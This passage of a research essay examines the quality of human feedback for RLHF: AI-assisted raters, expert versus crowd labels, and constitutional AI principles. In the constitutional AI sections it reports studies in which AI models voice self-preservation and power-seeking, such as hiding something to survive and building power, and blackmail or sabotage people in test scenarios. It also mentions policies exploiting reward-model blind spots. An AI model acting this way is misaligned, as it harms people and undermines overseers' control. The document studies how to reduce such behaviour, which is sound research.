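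Another Attune question shows how AI help can be mistaken for reflection. A user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. One reply discussed that specific point, and the other opened with general reassurance. Gemini divided the choice into smaller questions, such as which reply gave more empathetic validation, and answered them in favour of the reassuring reply. All three raters with this help chose that reply, while the participant and all three unaided raters had chosen the other. The assisted raters had worked through a series of considerations that Gemini had both selected and judged.

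### How far the comparison can be trusted

Shi and colleagues warn that their results do not establish that the help caused these changes. They collected the ratings in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random, so some of the differences may come from who was in each group. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people supplied all the unaided ratings for the household robot questions, compared with 43 for the version with smaller questions.

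Details of data collection can also distort such comparisons. At one stage, the unaided condition on one dataset had about seven ratings per question, while the assisted conditions had about three. Larger panels vote more accurately, and this difference alone made assistance appear to reduce accuracy on that dataset. The researchers found and corrected the problem before their final results.

Over-reliance is still the most likely reason that accuracy rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong, a pattern that appeared with two different assistants. A group of generally weaker raters would tend to do worse on both kinds of question. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed people the AI's reasoning and verdict, using separate groups from a single pool of raters at about the same time. The exact size of the drop, from about 36% to about 21%, is much less certain.

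### Whose bias ends up in the ratings

A simple model shows how accuracy can stay level while the mistakes change. Suppose that raters with help adopt the AI's answer on a fraction w of questions, and otherwise answer as they would have done alone. Then:

**accuracy where the AI is wrong = (1 − w) × unaided accuracy**

**accuracy where the AI is right = (1 − w) × unaided accuracy + w**

The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% on Sonnet's mistakes implies that w is about 44% for Sonnet, and w is about 40% for Gemini. With these values, the second formula predicts accuracy of about 87% on the questions each AI got right. The actual figures were about 84% for Sonnet and 89% for Gemini, so the model is rough but reasonably close.

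Copying the AI changed overall accuracy so little because people and the AI were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Sonnet was right and unaided people wrong on 15.5% of questions, and the reverse was true on 12.7%. Replacing people's answers with Sonnet's on 44% of questions would gain 0.44 × 15.5 points and lose 0.44 × 12.7, a net gain of about one point.

In the earlier equation, r = v + b + e, this help replaces part of the raters' shared bias (b) with the assistant's errors. It can also turn independent noise (e) into shared bias. If three raters see the same wrong suggestion, they may all make the same mistake, and adding more raters who use the same assistant will not correct it.

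The exchange can still be worthwhile, because the AIs were far more accurate than unaided raters on the questions about law and medicine, so copying them made the ratings much better. A developer who only wants correct facts may not mind whose judgment a rating records, but learning what people would endorse on reflection requires ratings that contain people's own judgment. Jain and colleagues point out that, on questions about people's preferences, people are by definition more accurate than an AI.

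Another danger arises when the assistant resembles the model in training. Suppose the model recommends storing garlic oil on the counter because it learned from recipes that say so. An assistant trained on similar recipes may miss the error, and its approval could reassure a rater who had doubts. Using another company's model might not solve this. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes correlated more strongly with each other (0.60) than with those of unaided people (about 0.41). People's judgments are therefore useful partly because people make different mistakes than the models do, and raters who rely too much on the assistant reduce that advantage.

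Shi and colleagues suggest showing evidence without a verdict, or asking for the rater's own judgment before showing any advice. They recommend testing both on answers the AI gets wrong with high confidence. DeepMind's method sends people only the cases where the AI is unsure, so it would leave those answers to the AI. In the newer study, using confidence to choose between the AI's answer and a person's also worked poorly. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even the rule that did best on the test questions averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two was more accurate.

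### Whether better ratings would train a better model

All of this evidence concerns the label test. Help can bring ratings closer to the correct answer on some factual questions, but it can also move them towards an AI's mistakes. No published study appears to have trained one model on assisted human ratings and another on unaided ones, then compared how they behave. The nearest experiment is Liang and colleagues' shop, where training a chatbot on ratings that customers gave after learning the outcome improved its behaviour. But those customers were simulated, and they knew the outcome, whereas an assistant has to judge the answer itself.

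McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test of CriticGPT would compare programs written by models trained with and without its help. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledged that this might not hold, because critics may introduce consistent new biases into the ratings. They also did not know what balance between missed and invented bugs would be best for training.

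Training could make the benefit larger or smaller than it appears from the ratings. A policy trained on assisted ratings has to get its answers past both the rater and the assistant, which should be harder than fooling a hurried person alone. Wen and colleagues' reading model, for example, learned to invent quotations, which an assistant with access to the passage could easily catch. But if the assistant has a consistent blind spot, training will reward answers that exploit it, and raters who rely on the assistant will approve them.

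A direct experiment would collect assisted and unaided ratings of the same answers, train a reward model and a policy on each set, and test the policies on conflict cases. The people judging the results would need time to think, as well as facts and objections from a source other than the assistant used in training. Otherwise the assistant's mistakes could affect both the training and the test, and the policy that had learned them would appear to have improved.

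## Expert raters in place of crowd workers

A developer who wants informed ratings without an AI assistant's errors can hire people who already know the subject. A food safety inspector would reject the confident garlic oil answer within seconds. This is a snap judgment, but the inspector can make it because of years of practice and having worked through the reasons long ago. On this view, an expert's quick rating draws on earlier reflection that a crowd worker hasn't done.

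The argument works only if the expert has thought about similar cases before and learned whether their conclusions were right. Inspectors trace outbreaks back to kitchens, so they learn which food storage advice makes people ill. A doctor who rates a chatbot's reply to an invented patient gets no such feedback, because no real patient follows the advice.

### Facts, standards and values

Experts might know relevant facts, such as how the bacteria that cause botulism grow, and have practised standards, such as an editor's sense of what a summary must include. A more ambitious claim is that they also have better values, meaning a sounder view of how much risk to accept or how blunt to be.

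Evidence that experts know more does not support that last claim. A cancer doctor may know that a treatment adds four months of life on average and leaves most people too ill to travel. A patient who also knew this might still choose differently. In the earlier equation, r = v + b + e, hiring experts shrinks the part of b that comes from ignorance, but it also replaces the crowd's v with the experts' v. An expert's rating can therefore substitute for a crowd worker's reflective verdict only where the crowd worker would agree with it after learning what the expert knows.

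Ordinary users can miss what experts see. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) looked at advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants did not find the answers that experts called "perfect" significantly more usable than the others. Experts gave only 22 answers that label, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

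Crowd workers and experts can also apply different standards. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), both groups scored summaries for coherence, consistency, relevance and fluency. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 for every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied by criterion. The crowd workers seem not to have judged the four criteria separately. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two groups' agreement was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency.

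Better instructions can give raters part of a standard for judging answers. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid experts $250 an hour to judge answers, and all three experts on an item agreed about its correctness 61% of the time. This rose to 75% after they received instructions to focus on major errors and omissions.

### Where two common figures come from

Papers on RLHF often cite low agreement between crowd workers and better-qualified people. One such figure is 63%, from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic researchers compared their own choices with crowd workers' on about 320 pairs of answers, where guessing would have produced 50% agreement. They suspected the sample was poor because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

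Anthropic selected the crowd workers mainly for the quality of their writing and did not expect them to do much fact-checking, so it wasn't carelessness when they often preferred answers with broken web links. The researchers weren't experts on every subject that came up either, so the 63% is a comparison of crowd workers with AI researchers, not specialists.

Some of the disagreement was probably noise. The largest reward model, trained on the crowd's choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, as one would expect if training averaged out individual mistakes. But biases that the workers shared remained. In one test, the reward models scored a detailed, subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance.

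Researchers disagree with one another too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 73% agreement between researchers in an earlier summarisation project, about the same as the 72.6% among its own hired raters.

The other figure, that crowd workers get 19–37% of preferences wrong, appears to measure how often fairly expert raters disagreed with each other. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) defines noisy preferences as those that disagree with the truth, for which a domain expert's choice might stand in. It attributes the 19–37% to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). But the human raters on MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, were 58 "expert-level" people, mostly graduate students. They agreed with one another 81% of the time excluding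 ties and 63% including them, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time.

Disagreement between raters is a poor measure of error. If two raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, they disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of comparisons, though each is wrong on only 20%. If they share a bias, they can agree every time and both be wrong.

The MT-Bench raters' choices were not always firm, either. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some may have deferred to the AI too readily, but the result suggests that educated raters don't always do all the relevant reflection before making their first choice.

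### Experts and crowd workers on the same answers

The best dataset for comparing crowd workers with experts is MultiPref, one of two that Zhang and colleagues used to study disagreement. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of answers, each rated by two ordinary crowd workers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts rating each pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Jha does not give the same figure for crowd workers, but other numbers imply that they agreed on about 55% of the pairs on which the experts agreed. The experts therefore don't look much more consistent than the crowd.

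Jha compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. This avoids breaking ties within a group, but it leaves out many of the harder cases. Among MT-Bench raters, Jha also compared the benchmark's authors with the experts they recruited.

| Groups compared | Pairs of answers | Different label, counting ties | Opposite winner |
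|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref: experts and crowd workers | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| MT-Bench: authors and recruited experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |

Two groups of qualified people reversed each other's choices about as often as experts and crowd workers did. The datasets differ, but the similar rates are a reason to doubt that the crowd's lack of expertise explains the whole 9.2%.

Chance could also produce reversals at this rate. Suppose all four raters came from one population and each independently picked the better answer 80% of the time. Two raters would then agree on the better answer 64% of the time and on the worse one 4% of the time. Among cases where both pairs of raters agreed internally, the pairs would choose opposite winners

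**(2 × 0.64 × 0.04) / (0.64 + 0.04)² ≈ 11%**

of the time. This ignores ties and differences in difficulty, so it doesn't show that the groups have the same preferences. It does show that 9.2% is weak evidence that they have different ones. Comparing one pair of crowd workers with another would help, but MultiPref has only two per item.

Some evidence suggests that experts and crowd workers differ systematically. Jha had three language models judge MultiPref answers, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This may be because the models had learned from crowd workers' preferences, but Jha did not test that explanation. Noisier expert labels could also explain the gap. In the study of summaries, however, language models agreed more with experts than with the crowd on three of the four criteria.

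Both groups ranked MultiPref's six language models in the same order, because many of their differences cancelled out. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so Jha suspects that the choice of raters would affect it more than it affected the ranking, but did not train one. Zhang and colleagues did train reward models on MultiPref, but on all four raters' labels together. No published study appears to have compared a reward model trained on the expert labels with one trained on the crowd labels. The prediction test would also need reflective verdicts.

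### Doctors' judgments in training and testing

Medicine suits expert raters because the facts matter a great deal and most users don't know them. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests answers to health questions against written criteria based on physicians' judgments. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets each criterion. Some criteria apply to a single conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria cover common issues such as emergency referrals and asking for missing information.

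Physicians also graded answers against the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on only about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

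Most of the variation in judgments was specific to the case. Differences between individual physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4% of it, and leaving out the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. More information about the patient might therefore help physicians agree, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

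Turning expert judgments into an automatic test adds another source of error. *MeditronFO* (2026) used the same physicians' criteria as OpenAI but a different grader, Google's Gemma-4-31B. One OpenAI model scored 6.9 points higher on HealthBench than OpenAI had reported, and 11.6 points higher on the benchmark's hard questions.

OpenAI has used clinicians' judgments in training as well. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, and others rated the safety of models' answers or advised on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, used them to teach the model and measure its progress, and reviewed its definitions and policies with outside experts.

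Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 answers. They found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. This is close to a behaviour test, since the experts judged the trained model's answers in difficult conversations. But the result cannot show how much the clinicians' input contributed, because the new model differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and OpenAI did not compare it with a model trained on crowd workers' ratings of the same conversations.

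### When experts disagree on principle

Clinicians agreed much less in a study that asked for finer judgments. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models on eight aspects of safety and quality. The prompts were invented messages about problems such as psychosis, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters give every answer identical scores and about 0 if their scores are unrelated. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum acceptable.

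The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous, and least about ADHD. Their disagreements were consistent, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews revealed three approaches: prioritizing safety, prioritizing keeping the patient engaged, and giving more weight to the patient's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreements came from different clinical philosophies rather than measurement error.

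For example, one psychiatrist might want a chatbot to give a crisis number immediately, while another might worry that an abrupt referral would end the conversation. If they score an answer that gives the number immediately 5 and 1, its average is 3, the same as a mediocre answer that both score 3. A reward model trained on the averages could not distinguish the two answers.

Some of this disagreement may be about facts. Researchers could in principle test whether an early referral makes people stop talking, though not how much risk is worth taking to keep someone engaged. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each philosophy is, and they saw only isolated messages, without the history they would have for a real patient.

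Narrower questions seem to produce better agreement. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts judged whether answers to professional problems met specific criteria, and their agreement was 0.589 on a scale where 0 is chance. But some narrow questions are still hard to agree on. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained raters scored emotional support from language models on three qualities. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.80 for "soothe" and 0.69 for "reframe", but only 0.40 for "endorse".

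### Biases that experts share

Experts can also agree because they have the same bias. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and members of the public both rated language models' answers above answers by licensed therapists. The models' answers may have been better. But if fluent, encouraging prose makes advice seem better than it is, the therapists' training did not protect them from it.

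A profession can add its own biases. Doctors who have learned to avoid blame might all favour answers that send the user to a doctor, even for minor problems, and their agreement would make this bias look like knowledge. Adding raters from outside the profession, such as patients, might expose it.

### Who counts as an expert on values

It is unclear whom a developer should hire for moral questions. A moral philosopher has probably heard more objections than most people and may be quicker to notice an inconsistency, which is an advantage if reflection means facing the strongest objections. But philosophers can't check a moral verdict the way a forecaster can check a prediction against the weather. People usually judge a claim to moral expertise by whether they find the expert's verdicts plausible, which relies on the same judgment the expert was supposed to improve.

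Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right choice of rater depends on the rater's role. If raters extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, the best raters are those who can predict what the designers would say. If raters provide evidence about facts, including moral facts if there are any, relevant expertise counts. Evidence about what a community believes can instead come from a representative sample with no special qualifications. Raters may also have authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the people it affects, and a panel of experts would have no special claim to that authority.

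Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and choosing raters for each. For a question about cancer treatment, doctors could check the survival figures, and a representative group could judge how bluntly the chatbot should state them. These questions can't always be fully separated, since a doctor's idea of a "safe" answer includes a view about acceptable risk.

To teach a model what people would endorse on reflection, expert raters only have to predict what other people would conclude after learning the facts and hearing the objections. This takes a more modest kind of expertise than knowing the moral truth. Researchers could test who predicts best by collecting quick ratings from philosophers, clinicians and crowd workers, and comparing them with the reflective verdicts of a separate sample of ordinary people. The group whose ratings matched most closely would be the best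 source of labels for that kind of question, whatever its members' qualifications.

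## Feedback guided by written principles

A developer can also keep the same raters but ask them which of two answers better meets a written principle, such as "choose the answer that is safer to follow", rather than the usual question of which they prefer. In the garlic oil example, a rater who has never heard of botulism might still pick the confident answer, but a rater who is looking for dangers may hesitate over food that sits on a counter for a month. In the earlier equation, r = v + b + e, a principle can reduce the part of b that comes from attending to the wrong thing, such as tone, but it can't supply a fact the rater doesn't know.

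A principle also changes v, because it builds in someone's decision about what counts as good. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, measured the harmlessness of several Anthropic models in two ways. In the first, crowdworkers compared pairs of answers and were told to mark down evasive ones when both were harmless. In the second, workers tried to get harmful content out of a model and rated their success from 0 to 4, and a language model learned to predict these ratings. One model, which had become evasive and tended to refer hard questions to human experts, was the most harmless of three on the predicted ratings, but its results in the comparisons got worse as training continued.

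The two groups of workers may not have disagreed at all. Whoever wrote the instructions had decided that dodging a question is a fault, and the comparisons reflected that decision. Raters who follow a guideline apply its author's judgment, which matches their own judgment on reflection only if they would still accept the guideline after thinking it over.

### How an AI compares answers under a principle

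In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model makes some of the comparisons in place of a person. The "constitution" is the list of principles it applies. Kundu and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Collect questions that are likely to bring out the behaviour of interest, such as whether an AI would resist being switched off. People or a language model can write them.
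2. Have a model write two answers to each question.
3. Show a second model, the feedback model, the question, both answers and one principle, in the form of a multiple-choice question. Record the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B".
4. Train a reward model on these probabilities.
5. Train a policy to score well with the reward model.

If the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.1 and "B" a probability of 0.4, with the rest spread over other words, the researchers rescale these to 0.2 and 0.8. They then train the reward model to give B an 80% chance of being better, whereas one person's choice would record only that that person preferred B.

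The feedback model in this study had only been pretrained. It saw some worked examples before each comparison, so people guided it with more than the principle. The researchers drew the principle at random from several wordings each time, because earlier work had found that this made the reward model more robust. They also got better reward models when a small model wrote the answers, possibly because its answers varied more; a reward model can't learn much about a principle from two nearly identical answers.

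### One principle in place of a list

Kundu and colleagues wrote four detailed principles against each of five traits an AI might show: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation, or for self-replication; a tendency to take risks; and insistence on having an identity of its own. They then tried replacing all of these principles with one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", in nine wordings.

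In the cleanest comparison, the researchers trained two reward models on the same questions and answers, changing only the principles. They tested them on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, and every question had a risky answer and a harmless one. One question asked whether the AI would say it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals. The general principle worked nearly as well as the detailed ones on some traits and slightly worse on average. It did worst on insistence on an identity, where a reward model trained with it scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity, so a model is less likely to work out the desired answer without a specific instruction.

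The researchers trained reward models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters, and performance on these traits jumped between the two largest. The general principle seemed to work only at 175 billion parameters, but with detailed principles, the 52-billion model could already handle simpler traits such as desire for power.

On more ordinary kinds of harm, the general principle did better than the detailed ones in a test of 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers had all agreed. A reward model trained with the general principle on a broad set of questions even beat one trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. But the crowdworkers' verdicts were the answer key, so this result shows that a model can use a principle to predict quick judgments, including any mistakes most people make.

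The researchers then trained three policies from the same starting model on the same prompts.

| Source of the harmlessness reward | Human ratings of helpfulness used too? | Harmlessness, according to crowdworkers | Stated wishes for power and survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier list of principles | Yes | The standard for comparison | Still fairly common |
| "Best for humanity" | Yes | Nearly as good | Much rarer |
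| "Best for humanity" | No | As good at first, then worse as the policy became evasive | Much rarer |

The first two policies were about equally helpful. The researchers measured stated wishes with 65 questions that an earlier model had repeatedly answered badly. One asked what the AI would do if others wanted to take away something essential to its survival. The policy trained on the earlier list suggested hiding it, making allies and building power. The second policy in the table said it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

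Some of this improvement may come from a general reluctance to state opinions or preferences. On a separate set of yes-or-no questions, the policies trained on the general principle mostly answered "No", even when asked whether they would say that we should welcome immigrants. In longer answers, they explained that an AI shouldn't express opinions on such matters. A model that avoids stating any preference will also avoid stating a wish for power. Kundu and colleagues do not assume that the models have desires, and they leave open whether removing such statements makes a system safer.

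None of the nine wordings refers to what people would endorse on reflection. The closest refer to what would please "someone who deeply loves humanity" or a person concerned only with human welfare. Such a person has better motives than a hurried rater but not necessarily more knowledge, and could recommend keeping garlic oil on the counter without knowing that this risks botulism. A principle meant to capture what people would endorse on reflection would have to specify what the imagined person knows and which objections they have heard.

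### Which principles match ratings, and which ones models follow

A principle's wording modestly affects how well it matches people's choices. In *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a small language model, Llama-3-8B, applied 185 principles to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen between two answers. On average, the model's choice matched the person's 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

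Positively worded principles ("choose the response that is most reliable") matched better than negatively worded ones ("least unreliable"). Their odds of a match were 27% higher, which would raise a match rate of 55% to about 61%. Principles about what an answer does matched roughly one percentage point more often than principles about the assistant's character.

The principle "Choose the response that provides the better answer" was one of the best matches for helpfulness, at 68.5%. It is hardly a principle, and it is close to the question the raters had answered. Principles score higher on this measure when they reproduce ordinary ratings, so one that identified reflective verdicts perfectly would lose points whenever those verdicts differed from the ratings.

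Kyrychenko and colleagues also trained a version of Llama-3-8B on the 58 principles of Anthropic's earlier constitution. Another copy of Llama then compared the trained version's answers with the original model's, one principle at a time.

| Principle | How often the judge preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Avoid aggression | 63% |
| Be cautious with medical advice | 62% |
| Respect human rights | 34% |
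| Be friendly | 26% |
| Put humanity first | 25% |
| Average of all 58 | 46% |

The trained model resisted misuse better than the original, but the judge rated it slightly lower overall for following the constitution. It did best on specific prohibitions and badly on most broad, positive aims, although people's choices had matched the positive principles better. The researchers suggest that models apply rules rigidly, while people adapt them to the situation. The training data may also have contributed, since all of it came from conversations about harm. This could have taught the model to give cautious answers, which are rarely aggressive but often seem unfriendly.

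The poor result for "humanity first" is less surprising given Kundu and colleagues' finding about size, since this model had only eight billion parameters. The result is weak evidence about today's largest models, but it is a reason to doubt that a broad, positive instruction such as "choose what the user would endorse on reflection" would have much effect on small ones.

### Training on the reasons behind a constitution

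*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) describes Anthropic's earlier constitution as a set of explicit principles and guardrails that left little room for judgment in particular situations. The company now relies on a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models and has final authority over the rest of their training. The document has about 20,000 words, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*, and Anthropic uses it both in training on example answers and in reinforcement learning. When it published the document, Anthropic wrote that explaining its reasons should make training more likely to produce good values.

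In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested part of that idea. They placed Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, in fictional situations that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Then they trained it on different sets of examples and measured how often it did these things.

| Training examples | How often the model misbehaved |
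|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its values | about 3% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas, with each answer rewritten to fit the constitution | about 1% |
| The same advice without the rewriting | 19% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. The examples in the fourth row worked at least as well with a small fraction of the text. They resembled the test less, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

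Selecting examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even less well than the 15% in the second row. The researchers think that reward model poorly captured how an AI should behave in such situations. This suggests that a written standard can extend to new kinds of cases more reliably than a reward model trained for ordinary chat, but the study tested only one such reward model.

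The last two rows compare advice with and without a rewriting step, in which Claude read the answer next to the relevant section of the constitution and revised it. Both versions had a principle behind them, because the model had already seen part of the constitution when it drafted the answer. The comparison therefore shows the value of revising with the constitution in view, rather than the value of having a principle at all. Revising without one might have achieved some of the improvement.

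These situations also aren't conflict cases in the sense used here, because almost everyone condemns blackmail immediately and would still condemn it after a week's thought. The experiment shows that reasons help a model do what people already approve of, but not that they help it work out what people would approve of after reflection.

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. But after training of this kind, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what the model itself believes. A model might similarly learn what people would endorse on reflection without treating it as its own standard.

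Other methods make the model's reasoning look more like reflection. *Reflect* (2026) describes a procedure that needs no training, in which the model drafts an answer given the principles, evaluates and criticises the draft, then revises it. This made answers follow the principles more closely and was especially good at reducing rare but serious violations. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to do the same in a single response. Each training prompt comes with a different random set of principles so that the model learns to reason about principles in general. The tests use principles it has never seen.

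Both methods measure success by how well a model conforms to the supplied principles, so a model could score well by carefully applying a bad principle. The same is true of pipelines like the one in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), where an AI judge reads the constitution and rewards answers that comply with it.

Constitutions also tend to change some values more than others. *MedConstBench* (2026) gave ten language models cases in medical ethics, with and without various constitutions. Scores for justice and for respecting the patient's choices started lower and changed most, while scores for doing good to the patient were already high and hardly changed. No constitution improved every score. A constitution can therefore shift the balance between respecting a patient's refusal and protecting the patient's health. Clinicians disagree about this balance, so a higher score for one value doesn't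 show that patients or doctors would prefer the new balance after deliberating.

### What pretraining adds to a vague principle

A model given only the principle "do what's best for humanity" must get most of the phrase's meaning from pretraining. If training on such a principle works, the reason may be what the model learned in pretraining.

Kundu and colleagues largely concede this. They call it a potentially huge problem that the AI interprets the principle itself, and that its interpretation depends on culture, language and era, and presumably on the pretraining data. The preface to *Claude's Constitution* also relies on the AI's interpretation. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, given how much human text Claude has learned from.

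*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of this dependence. The researchers asked language models whether an instruction was undesirable, such as one to leave a kitchen with the stove on, and compared the answers with people's labels. They put each constitution in the prompt and did no training. On questions based on hospital injury reports, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 89.7% of the time with no constitution and 91.1% with the one-line principle "best for humanity". The set had 319 instructions, so the principle added no more than five correct answers. Accuracy rose to 94.7% with a short constitution that Gemini had written from pictures of everyday scenes.

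In a second test, the researchers told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still follow its constitution strictly. If the model then did badly, that would show the constitution had depended on the model's own values.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
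| "Best for humanity", amended ten times | 384 | 86.2% | 65.4% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 rules inspired by science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Short and long constitutions worked about equally well in normal conditions. When values were reversed, the short ones lost 20 points or more and the long ones lost less than seven. A rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" means the same thing regardless of a model's values, but the meaning of "best for humanity" depends on them.

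Gemini wrote the two long constitutions in the table, so they still depend partly on what it learned about safety in pretraining. That influence entered when the model wrote the rules instead of when it applied them, so people can read and correct the rules before anyone uses them, as Sermanet and colleagues recommend. One of their generated constitutions protected fragile items, and the model concluded from it that nobody should cut a banana.

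The amendments in the table are a kind of reflection on rules, in which a language model invents a case where a rule gives the wrong result, then changes the rule to handle it. For example, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead. More rounds of this improve a rule only if the amendments are good. Five rounds raised the average accuracy of one set of 32 rules, across normal and reversed conditions, from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

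The pretraining objection is right about where the knowledge comes from, but a principle still does something that pretraining can't do alone. It can change which way the labels point in conflict cases. In the earlier example, raters took the snap option in 80% of them, so each label favoured the snap target by 1.2 bits on average. Suppose a feedback model, asked what people would endorse on reflection, took the snap option in only 30% of them. Each label would then be worth

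**0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8 bits**

to the snap target, so more training would strengthen the reflective target's head start instead of wearing it away. The 30% is invented, and everything depends on it. If the feedback model shared the raters' taste for confident answers, its labels would do the same damage as theirs. The poor results when language models simulated people's deliberations are a reason for caution.

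Different models may also read the same principle differently, as one would expect if reward models built on Llama and Gemma keep different leanings. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports a related result, in which two language models wrote principles to explain the same human ratings. DeepSeek's principles emphasised understanding the user's concerns and relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's focused more on practical advice and managing the conversation. The two sets predicted held-out ratings almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%, so the ratings could not show which set the raters had followed, or whether they had followed any principle.

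Courts have long used precedent to limit this freedom. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who interpret a general rule in light of earlier cases and rely more on their own values when a case is unlike any before it. Some alignment researchers already work with collections of decided cases. A developer could attach such cases to a principle about considered judgment, each with the verdict people reached after learning the facts and hearing objections. The standard would then include some actual human reflection, and the model would have to infer less of it.

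### Testing an appeal to considered judgment

To find out whether the appeal to reflection has any effect, researchers would give the same rater the same cases with and without it, and score both sets of choices against verdicts people reached after real reflection. None of the experiments above did this. Kundu and colleagues used a suitable design, changing only the principles, but none of the principles mentioned reflection and they collected no reflective verdicts. Kutasov and colleagues compared training with and without a constitution-guided rewrite, but scored the models on blackmail and similar acts.

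A direct test could use three questions about each pair of answers:

- Which answer is better?
- Think carefully. Which answer is better?
- Which answer would people endorse after learning the relevant facts and hearing the strongest objections?

The second question controls for the possibility that any longer instruction makes a rater try harder. If the third did no better than the second, mentioning facts and objections would have added nothing. An AI can answer all three questions afresh, but each person should see only one question about a given pair, because they would remember their first choice. As with assisted rating, the reflective verdicts must not depend on the AI under test.

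Such a study would be expensive because it would need many conflict cases. If the appeal raised accuracy in those cases from 40% to 50%, researchers would need up to about 390 of them to have a good chance of detecting the change. If one pair in 20 is a conflict case, finding that many would require reflective verdicts on nearly 8,000 pairs. Researchers could look for likely conflicts first, but an AI doing the search would miss the errors it shares with people.

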